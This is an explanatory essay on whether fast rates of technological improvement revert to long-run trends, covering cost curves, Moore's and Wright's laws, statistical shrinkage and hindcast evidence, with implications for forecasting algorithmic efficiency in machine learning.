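# Do Very Fast Rates of Technological Improvement Revert to Long-Run Trends, and What Follows for Algorithmic Efficiency in Machine Learning

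## How fast a technology improves, and how that is measured

The rate of technological improvement is how much cheaper or better at its job a technology becomes each year. Engineers and economists estimate it from long records of cost or performance and use it to forecast future cost or performance. The rate varies widely between technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assembled cost histories for 66 technologies, from milk to DNA sequencing. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. They note that coal still cost about what it did in 1890 after inflation, and that electricity from American nuclear plants had become more expensive.

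Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, appears to be improving faster than the top of that range. On several estimates, the computation needed to train an AI system to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three or more every year. DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection, improved by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Forecasts of AI depend heavily on whether such rates last or slow to something more ordinary.

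### Cost curves and logarithmic rates

A cost curve plots the inflation-adjusted price of a unit, such as a kilowatt-hour, a transistor or a tonne of ethylene, against the year. A performance curve does the same for a quantity that rises, such as calculations per second per dollar.

It is hard to choose a unit that stays comparable as a technology improves. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared 62 technologies by unit cost alone, but acknowledged that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the discrete transistors that preceded it. Television sets improved dramatically while the unit stayed "one television", so their price record understates the progress. The problem is milder for electricity, where making generation cleaner and safer adds to the cost and so looks like a failure to improve.

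Suppose now that a cost falls by the same percentage every year. On an ordinary graph the line plunges and then flattens: with an axis tall enough for $1,910, every solar price below $19 sits in the bottom hundredth of the page. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same record is a straight line. The algebra is short. If cost starts at p₀ and improves at a steady rate g, then

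p(t) = p₀ · e^(−gt), and so ln p(t) = ln p₀ − gt,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The second equation is a straight line in t, and its slope gives the rate of improvement in the strict sense: the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost or performance. Solar's fall by a factor of about 2,330 over 57 years comes to some 11 halvings, one every five years, at an average g of 0.14.

Logarithmic rates are convenient because they add. A year at 0.5 followed by a year at 0.3 gives a total of 0.8, whereas two successive price cuts of 50% give a total cut of 75%, not 100%. Each year, a rate g multiplies performance by e^g and cuts cost by the fraction 1 − e^(−g), so performance doubles every 0.693/g years.

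| Rate as usually stated | Factor per year | Yearly fall in cost | Logarithmic rate | Doubling time | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly fall in cost | 1.11x | 10% | 0.105 | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| Doubling every two years | 1.41x | 29% | 0.347 | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 3x a year | 3x | 67% | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 10x a year | 10x | 90% | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 1 year |

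Percentage rates can be ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more when improvement is fast. A doubling every two years can be described as a 41% yearly rise in performance or a 29% yearly fall in cost, and it is sometimes hard to tell which kind of percentage an author means. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patent citations to estimate rates for 1,757 technology domains. The fastest, a class of network-management software, had an estimated rate of 228.8% a year. Their equation puts the rate in the exponent, so this means improvement by a factor of 9.9 a year (e^2.288), rather than the factor of 3.3 that an ordinary yearly increase of 228.8% would give.

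Farmer and Lafond's technologies fall into two clusters on the logarithmic scale. Five (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) improved at rates between 0.36 and 0.84. None of the other 61 improved faster than about 0.12.

Annual rates of improvement extrapolated from short records can be unrealistically high. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training computation, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates that a fivefold improvement every month would compound to a factor of 5 to the power 12, or about 244 million, in a year. He sets this aside as an outlier.

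### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since used "Moore's law" to mean the more general hypothesis that a technology improves exponentially with time, at a rate g specific to that technology. The rate can be slow, such as 2% a year for milk. The law is easy to use because its only input is time, but this also makes it rather mysterious, since it leaves out the effort that goes into improvement.

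Wright's law is older and has a more natural explanation. In 1936, Theodore Wright found that the unit cost of aeroplanes fell as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. If c is unit cost and z is cumulative production, then c is proportional to z^(−α), where the constant α differs between technologies. Each doubling of z therefore multiplies unit cost by 2^(−α). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) uses the standard name, the learning rate, for the resulting fractional fall in cost, 1 − 2^(−α). With α at 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by about 20%. The popular explanation is learning by doing, but the formula does not specify a cause, and economies of scale or research spending could produce the same pattern.

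In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) gathered data on 4,405 rocket launches and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025. Cost dropped by 21.2% for each doubling of the cumulative payload. Their fitted trend over time is a decline of 2.9% a year, but the first and last values alone imply 4.7%. No single yearly rate describes the record well, because costs fell sharply in the 1960s, stayed roughly flat from the end of the Apollo programme to the early 1990s, and then fell again.

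The two laws look like rivals, one about time and the other about production. Yet they coincide whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. Take logarithms of Wright's law:

ln c = constant − α · ln z.

If ln z rises by r every year, then ln c falls by α · r every year, which is Moore's law with g = α · r. For example, if cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years, then cost falls 20% every two years, or 10.6% a year. An observer who tracked only cost over time would report a steady exponential trend.

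The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially in almost all of their 62 technologies. This is the main reason forecasts from the two laws have been about equally accurate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, add that Wright's law can show a clear advantage only where production growth fluctuates a great deal, which it doesn't in most of the records. The direction of causation is also unclear, because falling prices attract buyers and may therefore increase production as well as result from it.

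Wright's law and Moore's law have similar track records, but they have different implications for whether a fast rate of improvement will last. If production growth in the example above slowed so that the next doubling took ten years instead of two, the yearly fall in cost would shrink from 10.6% to 2.2% under Wright's law but stay at 10.6% under Moore's law. Decades of data from a period of exponential growth provide very little evidence about which of these to expect when that growth stops.

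### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

An AI model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model does well on example data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as a single addition or multiplication.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the total is easy to confuse with the speed of the machine. The NVIDIA A100, a processor used for AI training, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A hundred A100s would do the same work in under two hours, but the training compute would be the same. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times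 the number of word-fragments in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion word-fragments of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 64 weeks of one A100 at full speed.

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer needs less training compute to reach a fixed capability. Machine-learning researchers had long reported progress as higher test scores, which measure it poorly. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observe that going from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though each is a gain of five points. The first removes nearly all the errors and the second a little under half. They instead fixed the score at the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and counted the operations later designs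 needed in training to match it. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or improved by about 1.7x a year.

A measure that counts operations, unlike one that counts dollars, excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. In a public contest that Hernandez and Brown describe, entrants cut the cost of training a classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, partly through cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips. But an operation count still reflects more than algorithms, because better training data also lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute. Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress".

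Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define efficiency gains more exactly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If an old method uses C operations and a new method matches its performance with C/f(C), the efficiency gain is f(C). Much of the earlier work treated f as a constant, such as 3. They write it as a function of C because the saving may depend on the size of the training run. This possibility raises the same problem as telling Moore's law from Wright's law. The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and when scale grows exponentially, gains that come with scale look the same as gains over time.

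Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a developer uses five times as much training compute as a rival did two years earlier, with methods that are four times as efficient, its effective compute is 20 times the rival's. The rival would have needed 20 times as much compute to produce the same model with its old methods. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, based on a 300,000-fold increase in training compute and a 25-fold increase in efficiency. They call the estimate speculative, and it uses one image-recognition task to represent the whole field. Heim and Koessler stress that effective compute is always relative to a chosen measure of performance, so a different test can give a different number.

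### Five years of compounding

The fast rates of improvement in machine learning are also uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates ranging from 3x to 60x a year for how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Ho's best guess is around 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and he warns that this guess could easily change.

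Over five years, efficiency grows about 8-fold at 1.5x a year, 243-fold at 3x, and 100,000-fold at 10x. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. Training a model with exactly that much compute would take about 53,000 A100 processors running at full speed for a week. Five years later, matching that model would take about 7,000 processors for a week if efficiency had improved at 1.5x a year, 218 at 3x, and at 10x a single processor for under four days. *The Closing Window* concludes that if the trend continues unabated, control over large computing clusters will eventually stop being a way to control dangerous models.

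A forecast several years ahead depends on both the current rate of improvement and how long that rate lasts. Mistaking 3x per year for 10x throws off a one-year forecast by a factor of only 3.3. Over five years, the error grows to a factor of 411, but only if the rate persists. A field that improves 10x in its first year and 1.5x in each of the next four gains about 51x in total, compared with 243x for a field that improves 3x every year.

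## What it means for an improvement rate to revert

People who expect a very fast rate of improvement to "revert to trend" can mean different things. Some mean that performance will fall back to where the old trend would have put it. Others mean that the technology will keep its gains but return to its old pace of improvement. Some may doubt that a few fast years reveal the true rate, and so lower their estimate toward the rates of similar technologies. Others may think that little remains to improve. Still others may suspect that the fast rate was partly measurement error, and that people noticed it only because it was so fast.

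An invented example shows how much the choice affects a forecast. Suppose a technology improved at a logarithmic rate of 0.4 (about 1.5x a year) for many years, and then at 1.1 (about 3x a year) for the last five. How much will it improve over the next ten years?

| What happens next | Logarithmic gain over ten years | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays at 1.1 | 11.0 | about 60,000x |
| The excess over 0.4 shrinks by a fifth each year | 6.5 | 665x |
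| The true rate is halfway between 1.1 and a group average of 0.1 | 6.0 | about 400x |
| The rate drops to 0.4 at once | 4.0 | 55x |
| Only 3 logarithmic units of improvement remain possible | at most 3.0 | at most 20x |
| Performance returns to the old trend line | 0.5 | 1.6x |

All six forecasts start from the same fast spell, but the highest is about 36,000 times the lowest. In the equations below, x(t) is the natural logarithm of performance in year t, m is the technology's long-run rate, and e(t) is a random shock in year t.

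### Return to the trend line

The most familiar way to draw a trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat every departure from it as noise:

x(t) = x(0) + m·t + e(t).

Farmer and Lafond point out that earlier work on Moore's law typically modeled performance as a trend line plus shocks that are independent from year to year. In such a model, a good year has no effect on later years, so the best forecast for any later year is on the line, however far above it performance is today.

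In the example, performance rose by 5.5 logarithmic units during the fast years, while the old line rose by 2.0. The technology is therefore 3.5 units above the line, or 33 times better than the old trend would have made it. Over the next ten years the line rises by another 4.0 units, so performance needs to gain only 0.5 units to meet it, which is the 1.6x in the table. Taken literally, the model puts performance back on the line after a single year, which would require the technology to become 22 times worse.

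A return to the trend line is hard to believe for know-how, since engineers who have found a better design do not usually lose it. It is more plausible for prices. A glut can push a price below its line until the surplus sells, and a shortage can push it above. Most of Farmer and Lafond's records are costs, but a few are prices, and a price can return to its line even when the underlying technology has not.

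The fast spell also fits this model poorly. The gap above the line grew steadily, from 0.7 to 1.4, 2.1, 2.8 and then 3.5, whereas independent errors would scatter on both sides of the line.

### Reversion to the technology's own average

A small change to the equation makes gains permanent. In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

x(t) = x(t−1) + m + e(t).

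Adding up the years gives x(t) = x(0) + m·t + (the sum of all shocks so far). Only the last term differs from the trend-line model, but it changes the forecast greatly. Performance has no tendency to return to the old line, because the trend restarts each year from the current level. The expected rate is 0.4 from next year onward, which gives a 55x improvement over ten years. The technology keeps its 33-fold lead over the old trend indefinitely.

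This version has the fast spell end immediately, because the shocks have no memory. Farmer and Lafond also use one in which part of a year's shock carries over into the following year's change and then stops. For a longer memory, the rate itself has to vary. Let μ(t) be the underlying rate in year t:

μ(t) = m + φ·(μ(t−1) − m).

The constant φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that remains after each year. With φ = 0.8, the excess of 0.7 shrinks to 0.56 in the first year, 0.45 in the second and 0.36 in the third, halving about every three years. Over ten years it adds 2.5 units to the 4.0 from the long-run rate, for a total gain of 665x.

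The ten-year gain is very sensitive to φ. It is 110x when φ is 0.5 and 3,300x when φ is 0.9. If φ is 0, the rate drops immediately to 0.4, and if φ is 1, it never reverts. Two people who agree that the rate will revert to the technology's own average can therefore differ by a factor of 30 in the ten-year gain they predict.

A single technology's rate may also not decline smoothly, even if the expected rate does. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that the fast spell ends for good and the rate drops straight to 0.4. The expected rate then follows the same path as with φ = 0.8. But there is a 20% chance that the spell ends at once, giving a 55x gain over the decade, and about an 11% chance that it lasts the whole decade, giving a 60,000x gain.

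Something similar happens to national economies. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) studied growth in income per person and argued that forecasts for China and India relied too heavily on recent growth. They found that slowdowns in fast-growing countries were more likely to be sudden and large than gradual and small.

"Its own average" is also somewhat ambiguous. If the technology's record before the fast spell covers 20 years, its average over those years is 0.4, but its average over all 25 years, including the fast ones, is 0.54. A forecaster who uses the longer record forecasts a 221x improvement over the next ten years, instead of 55x. The difference would be larger for a technology with a shorter history.

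### Pull toward the group average

Pull toward the group average differs from the two ideas above because it is a claim about what a forecaster should believe, not about what the technology will do. It can be correct even if the technology's true rate never changes.

A rate of improvement measured over a few years is uncertain. If yearly changes are independent and scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of K, the average of n yearly changes has a standard error of K/√n. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing had a measured rate of 0.84 and a K of 0.83 over only 12 yearly changes, so the standard error is about 0.24. Transistors had a rate of 0.50 and a K of 0.24 over 37 yearly changes, which gives a standard error of about 0.04.

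Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more noisily, with the noise, K, roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate. They knew of no prior reason to expect this, but suggested that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return. The fastest rates are therefore often the least certain, especially when the record is short.

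A forecaster can offset some of this uncertainty by using information about other technologies. The shrinkage formula does so with a weighted average:

best estimate = w × (measured rate) + (1 − w) × (group mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ² is the variance of true rates across the group and s² is the error variance of the measured rate. If the technologies differ a lot and the measurement is good, w is close to 1 and the forecaster should mostly trust the measurement. If the technologies are similar and the measurement is poor, w is close to 0.

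Suppose the example technology belongs to a group with a mean rate of 0.1, and that true rates in the group have a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose too that K is 0.67, so that five years of data give a standard error of 0.3. The two variances are equal, w is one half, and the best estimate is 0.6. Ten years at 0.6 gives the 400x in the table. If the technology had averaged 1.1 over 20 years instead of five, the standard error would have been 0.15, the best estimate 0.9, and the ten-year gain about 8,100x. (This calculation ignores the technology's earlier years at 0.4, which a fuller forecast would also use.)

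Pritchett and Summers regressed each country's growth in one decade on its growth in the decade before. A coefficient of 1 would justify extrapolating a country's recent growth, while a coefficient of 0 would justify ignoring it and predicting the world average. The coefficient ranged from 0.21 to 0.38 between adjacent decades. At 0.3, a country that had grown seven percentage points faster than average in one decade would be expected to grow only about two points faster in the next. The coefficient doesn't show why the lead shrinks. Countries' underlying growth rates may change, or a decade's growth may be a noisy measure of a stable underlying rate.

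The estimate also depends on the choice of group, and the formula doesn't determine which group is right. Singh and colleagues estimated an average rate of 0.19 across their technology domains, with 82.7% of them below 0.25. But six of the 50 largest domains are in digital computing, including areas such as databases, caching and user interfaces, and these six average about 1.46. The estimate for a technology measured at 1.1 would therefore move down if the group is all technologies and up if the group is computing.

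Another complication is that the weights above assume that true rates follow a bell curve. Singh and colleagues found a very skewed distribution, in which most technologies improve slowly and a few improve extremely fast. Geneticists face a similar problem when they search for the gene variants with the strongest effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method, Tweedie's formula, that replaces the fixed weight with a correction based on the distribution of all the measurements. For a measured rate g with error variance s², it becomes

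best estimate = g + s² × (slope of ln p at g),

where p(g) is the density of measured rates at g. In the upper tail the slope is negative, so the correction lowers the estimate. It lowers it a lot where extreme values quickly become rarer, and only a little where the distribution has a long, thin tail.

The assumed shape of the distribution can make a substantial difference. Suppose that measured rates have the spread that Singh and colleagues report and that each has a standard error of 0.1. Assuming a bell curve with their mean and standard deviation would lower a measured rate of 1.1 to 0.97, while using the skewed curve they fitted would lower it only to 1.07. Applying the simple formula to a group with many slow technologies and a few very fast ones would therefore lower the estimates for some of the fast ones too much.

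### Approach to a limit

A technology can also slow down because it has nearly reached the best performance possible. In that case, neither its past average rate of improvement nor its group's average predicts where its rate will settle.

Let h be the headroom that remains, measured as the natural logarithm of the best possible performance divided by current performance. In the simplest saturating curve, the rate of improvement is proportional to the headroom:

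rate = r·h.

As the technology improves, h shrinks and so does the rate of improvement. With 3 units of headroom, the best possible performance is about 20 times the current one. If the rate starts at 1.1, then r is 0.37 and the rate halves every 1.9 years. After ten years, the technology is 18.6 times better and has almost stopped improving.

Real headroom can be quite small. Farmer and Lafond observe that coal-fired power plants turn only about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. No plant can exceed 100%, so the headroom in fuel efficiency is at most a factor of three, or 1.1 logarithmic units. One year of improvement at a rate of 1.1 would use all of it. They estimate that even a doubling of efficiency would only match about seven and a half years of average progress in solar panels.

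A technology can easily appear to be nearing a limit when it isn't. Many writers have described technologies as following an S-curve, in which improvement starts slowly, speeds up, and flattens near a ceiling. Singh and colleagues argue that most of these studies covered periods too short to support the claim, because a short stretch of noisy exponential growth can look like an S-curve by chance. They cite Clayton Christensen's finding that the flattening he saw in individual components was specific to particular firms, and Henderson's study of the optical equipment that prints patterns on chips, in which an apparent flattening did not last.

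### Noise, selection and regression to the mean

A measured rate can fall even though nothing about the technology has changed. Extreme measurements usually reflect some luck as well as any lasting difference, and the luck usually doesn't repeat. As *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts, Francis Galton found more than a century ago that tall parents have children who are shorter than themselves on average, while short parents have children who are taller. This doesn't mean that people are all converging on one height.

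*Regression to the mean* (2005), a methods paper for epidemiologists, explains that the effect is more noticeable when measurements have large errors or when researchers follow up only the cases with unusual first measurements. Studies of remarkable technologies often meet both conditions, because researchers choose technologies for their fast improvement, and fast improvement rates are noisy.

Suppose that 100 technologies all improve at a true rate of 0.2, and that each measured rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The technology with the highest measured rate will therefore appear to improve at about 0.45, doubling its performance every year and a half, when the true doubling time is three and a half years. If someone measures it again over another period, the expected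 rate is 0.2, so it will seem to have slowed by more than half. The technology with the lowest measured rate will first appear to be getting worse, at about −0.05, and then to recover.

The bias grows with the number of candidates. The fastest of three such technologies would appear to improve at a rate of about 0.28, and the fastest of 30 at about 0.40. Each of the 100 estimates is unbiased on its own, but picking the largest introduces the bias.

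*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the same problem for decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by it. It proposes Bayesian methods as a remedy, and the shrinkage formula is a simple example. For the 100 technologies, true rates do not vary, so τ² and w are both zero, and the formula moves the measured 0.45 all the way back to 0.2. Regression to the mean has no separate row in the table because noise and selection are the reason a measured rate overstates the truth, and shrinkage toward the group average is the correction. If the forecaster has chosen the group and the variances well, the estimate needs no further discount to account for the technology having been picked for being fast.

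Selection cannot explain every large gap, though. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers several random processes with the same mean and shows that the leader's expected score builds up from a "selection premium" at each step. The premium is how much the expected best score after the next step exceeds the current best. It is substantial when the competitors are close together, because any of them might take the lead, and close to zero when one is far ahead. Picking the luckiest of many similar technologies would not explain why transistors improved at 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.04, when most of Farmer and Lafond's technologies improved at about 0.12 or less.

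An error in a single data point can make an improvement rate appear to revert when the true rate has not changed. The average rate over a period depends only on the first and last values, so an error in the value shared by two consecutive periods raises one rate and lowers the other. Suppose that the logarithm of a technology's performance rises by a steady 0.4 per year, but someone overstates it by 0.5 in year five. The measured rate will be 0.5 for the first five years and 0.3 for the next five. The record will seem to show a burst of progress followed by a return to the old trend line.

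### Judging progress by its most famous measures

People who argue that technology is stagnating often cite a slowdown in Moore's law or in the growth of crop yields. These measures are important, but they are famous because they improved so much in the past. People who choose measures that are famous for past improvement should expect to find a slowdown even if technology as a whole is improving as fast as ever.

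Fast rates can revert without any measurement error. Imagine 100 technologies, of which ten boom in any given decade at a rate of 1.1 while the other 90 improve at 0.1, so the average rate is 0.2. Chance alone determines which ten boom each decade. Suppose an author takes the ten technologies that boomed in the last decade, which are now well known, and checks their rates in this one. On average, one is booming again and nine are not, so their mean rate has fallen from 1.1 to 0.2. The author reports a collapse, but the average across all 100 technologies is still 0.2 because others have started to boom.

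Someone forecasting any one of the ten technologies would have been right to expect a slowdown, but this selection makes it a mistake to treat their slowdown as evidence about technology in general. Pritchett and Summers compare the effect to the "curse" said to strike people who appear on the cover of *Time* magazine. Editors put people on the cover when they are doing exceptionally well, so their careers often go worse afterwards.

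A famous measure that speeds up again is therefore more informative than one that slows down, because it goes against the bias. Vaccines, for example, were already among medicine's best-known successes before the COVID-19 pandemic, and their development then arguably became even faster.

The obvious remedy is to choose technologies without looking at how fast they improved, but this is difficult. Farmer and Lafond selected theirs mainly by whether data were available, and people may be more likely to keep long records of things that are improving. They then dropped 13 of the 66 technologies from their forecasting tests because the improvement was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues come closer to covering all technologies, since their domains contain 97% of the US patents in their data. But they fitted their citation formula to 30 technologies that had performance records,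 so their results still depend partly on which technologies people chose to measure.

### How to tell them apart

Each kind of reversion leaves different evidence, though it is sometimes necessary to look at something other than the technology's rate.

A return to the trend line shows up in the level of performance. The example technology is 33 times better than its old trend implies. If it later slows to 0.4 and stays 33 times better, its rate has reverted but its level has not. It has returned to the line only if the lead shrinks toward nothing. A graph of yearly rates can obscure this difference, because a rate of 0.4 looks the same at any level of performance.

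The best way to find out whether the fast spell was measurement error is to measure the same years again with independent data. A second set of prices or a different performance test should give a lower rate if the first result was an error. If it gives 1.1 again, the spell was real, and any later slowdown needs another explanation. Waiting for later data is less useful, because measured progress would slow after either a false reading or a real but temporary boom.

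A rate that decays toward its average is harder to distinguish from a stable rate that someone has measured badly. In the example, the two give similar ten-year gains, 665x for the decaying rate and about 400x for the stable one. With φ = 0.8, the decaying rate starts at 0.96 and falls below 0.6 in the sixth year, while the group-average estimate puts the stable rate at 0.6 throughout. Noise could easily hide this difference in data on a single technology.

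A large group offers a better test of whether underlying rates change. If each member has a stable rate and the measurements are noisy, its measured rate in one decade should predict its rate 30 years later as well as it predicts the next decade's. If the underlying rates change, the prediction should get worse with time. In Pritchett and Summers's data, a country's growth in the 1960s had a correlation of 0.34 with its growth in the 1970s, 0.28 with the 1980s and 0.15 with the 1990s. For growth in the 1970s, the correlations with the next three decades were 0.34, 0.21 and −0.02. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.1, but the decline suggests that countries' underlying growth rates change, and not just the noise in the measurements.

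Comparing earlier rates as well as later ones can help show whether selection explains an apparent slowdown. If technologies are picked because they improved fastest in the 2000s, noise and temporary booms should make them look slower in both the 1990s and the 2010s. A general slowdown would not make them look slower in the 1990s. A comparison group chosen without regard to speed also helps. If famous technologies have slowed and this group has not, the slowdown probably results from how people chose the famous ones.

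If a limit is responsible, the slowdown should depend on the level of performance and not on how long the boom has lasted. Competing firms using the same basic design should slow at about the same level, even if some reach it years before others. Physics may also make it possible to estimate in advance how much improvement remains, as it does for coal plants.

It may take a long time to detect a limit from the rate alone. In the example, decay toward 0.4 produces a total gain of 3.9 logarithmic units after five years, while the saturating curve produces 2.5. With yearly noise of 0.67, this difference is slightly less than one standard deviation of the accumulated noise. After ten years the totals are 6.5 and 2.9, and the difference is only 1.7 standard deviations.

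## How well past rates predict later ones

One way to find out whether rates of improvement last is to make forecasts from old data and compare them with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond did this for the 53 of their 66 cost records that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each technology and every possible starting year, they measured the average rate over the previous five yearly changes and assumed that costs would keep falling from that year's level at that rate. Forecasts like these, which use only the data available at a past date, are called hindcasts. They made one for every horizon up to 20 years, for a total of 6,391.

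The five-year window was chosen because it allowed many tests, not because it gives the best forecasts. Most of the hindcasts still come from long records. The 13-year record for DNA sequencing yields 28 hindcasts, while the 79-year record for milk yields 1,270.

### How forecast errors grow

A forecast can miss because the forecaster misjudged the rate, or because new shocks arrive after the forecast. Suppose that yearly changes scatter independently around a constant rate with a standard deviation of K. The expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is then

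K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes in the window. The τ comes from future shocks: there are τ of them, each with a variance of K², and they add up. The τ²/m comes from the misjudged rate. An average of m changes has an error variance of K²/m, and an error in the rate does τ times as much damage after τ years, or τ² times as much once squared.

| Horizon | Squared error from future shocks | From the misjudged rate, 5-year window | From the misjudged rate, 16-year window |
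|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 20 years | 20 | 80 | 25 |

(All figures are multiples of K².)

When the rate is estimated from a five-year window, future shocks cause most of the error in forecasts up to five years ahead. Beyond that, most of the error comes from misjudging the rate because the window is too short. In a 20-year forecast, this accounts for four fifths of the squared error. Extrapolating a short burst of progress for decades is therefore especially prone to error, even if the technology's underlying rate never changes.

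The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as this formula predicts, but were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond could account for the difference by allowing successive yearly changes to be correlated.

### Gains mostly persist

These errors grow with the forecast horizon, which is evidence against a return to the trend line. If each shock affected only a single year, a forecaster who knew the line would do about as well 20 years ahead as one year ahead. Farmer and Lafond also report that forecasts starting from the current cost were more accurate on average than forecasts from a fitted trend line, especially over short horizons. A technology that has moved ahead of its old line usually stays ahead.

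This evidence isn't conclusive. Many of the records have only 15 or 20 data points, too few for the standard statistical tests that distinguish permanent shocks from temporary ones. Solar panels also seem to be a partial exception. Nagy and colleagues fitted a line to solar costs from 1977 to 2009. Expensive materials had pushed recent costs above the line, so their method predicted a sharp fall in the first year. Industry experts also expected the increase to be short-lived. Farmer and Lafond's new forecast from the 2013 price was consistent with the forecast from the old line, which suggests that the price had returned to that line.

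In the exception, expensive materials had raised the price of panels, but manufacturers had not become worse at making them. The hindcasts give little reason to expect gains from better designs to reverse.

### Longer records give better forecasts

Farmer and Lafond then repeated the exercise with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 years. The errors fell steadily as the window grew, roughly as they should if each technology has a constant underlying rate. If underlying rates often changed, the older years would at some point have become misleading and made the forecasts worse, but Farmer and Lafond found no sign of this at 16 years. They also tried windows of up to 35 years, for which only five technologies had enough data, and got similar results.

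The length of the window greatly changes the forecast after a recent burst. The invented technology from the previous section improved at 0.4 for many years and then at 1.1 for the last five. A five-year window gives a rate of 1.1 and a forecast of about 60,000x over ten years, while a 16-year window gives 0.62 and about 490x. The longer window was better on average across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, so forecasts should by default adjust the burst's rate heavily toward the technology's own average.

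The discount is needed because five years of data are noisy. The model has no mechanism that makes fast technologies slow down. Technologies look steadier than national economies, where growth in one decade only weakly predicts growth in the next.

The result is also an average over many ordinary fluctuations, and most of the technologies never had anything like a jump from 0.4 to 1.1. Farmer and Lafond say their data contain several clear breaks in trend. They did not model these separately, but concluded that they were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. If a technology really has moved to a new rate, an estimate based on a 16-year window would take many years to reflect the change. A forecaster who knows why progress sped up, and has reason to think the cause will last, can reasonably give more weight to recent years.

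### Fast technologies have wide forecast ranges

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier. Farmer and Lafond fitted the line K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × rate, where K is the noise. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in noise between technologies, although the five fastest technologies strongly influence it because they lie so far from the rest.

The line can be used to estimate the uncertainty of a typical forecast. At a rate of 0.1, K is about 0.10, and a ten-year forecast from five years of data has a central value of 2.7x and a one-standard-deviation range of 1.6x to 4.6x. At a rate of 0.5, K is 0.40, the central value is 148x, and the range is about 17x to 1,300x. With 16 years of data, the second range narrows to between 30x and 740x. These figures assume independent shocks, so the real ranges would be wider.

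Five years of well above average improvement are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting change in a fast-improving technology than in a slow one. The five-year average will often be 0.18 above or below the true rate when K is 0.40, but an error that large would be more than four standard errors when K is 0.10.

### Good years come in pairs

In Farmer and Lafond's random walk with carry-over, a good year tends to be followed by another:

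change in year t = average rate + v(t) + θ·v(t−1),

where v(t) is the new shock in year t. When θ is zero, there is no carry-over. They found positive values of θ in 35 of the 45 technologies for which they could estimate it sensibly, with a mean of 0.27. To match the size of the hindcast errors, however, they needed a value of 0.63.

If the moving-average parameter is 0.63, the correlation between successive yearly changes is 0.45, so a year that beats the average by 0.5 would typically be followed by one that beats it by about 0.23. If the parameter is 0.27, the second year's excess is only about 0.12. In either case the gains are permanent, but the expected rate returns to the average after the second year.

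Some of the apparent momentum may come from averaging. Many of the records give the average cost over each year. If the cost drops in July and stays down, that year's average falls by only about half the drop and the next year's average falls by the rest, so a single drop looks like two years of improvement. When a cost follows a random walk, this averaging alone produces a correlation of about 0.25 between successive yearly changes, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27, the same as the mean of the individual estimates.

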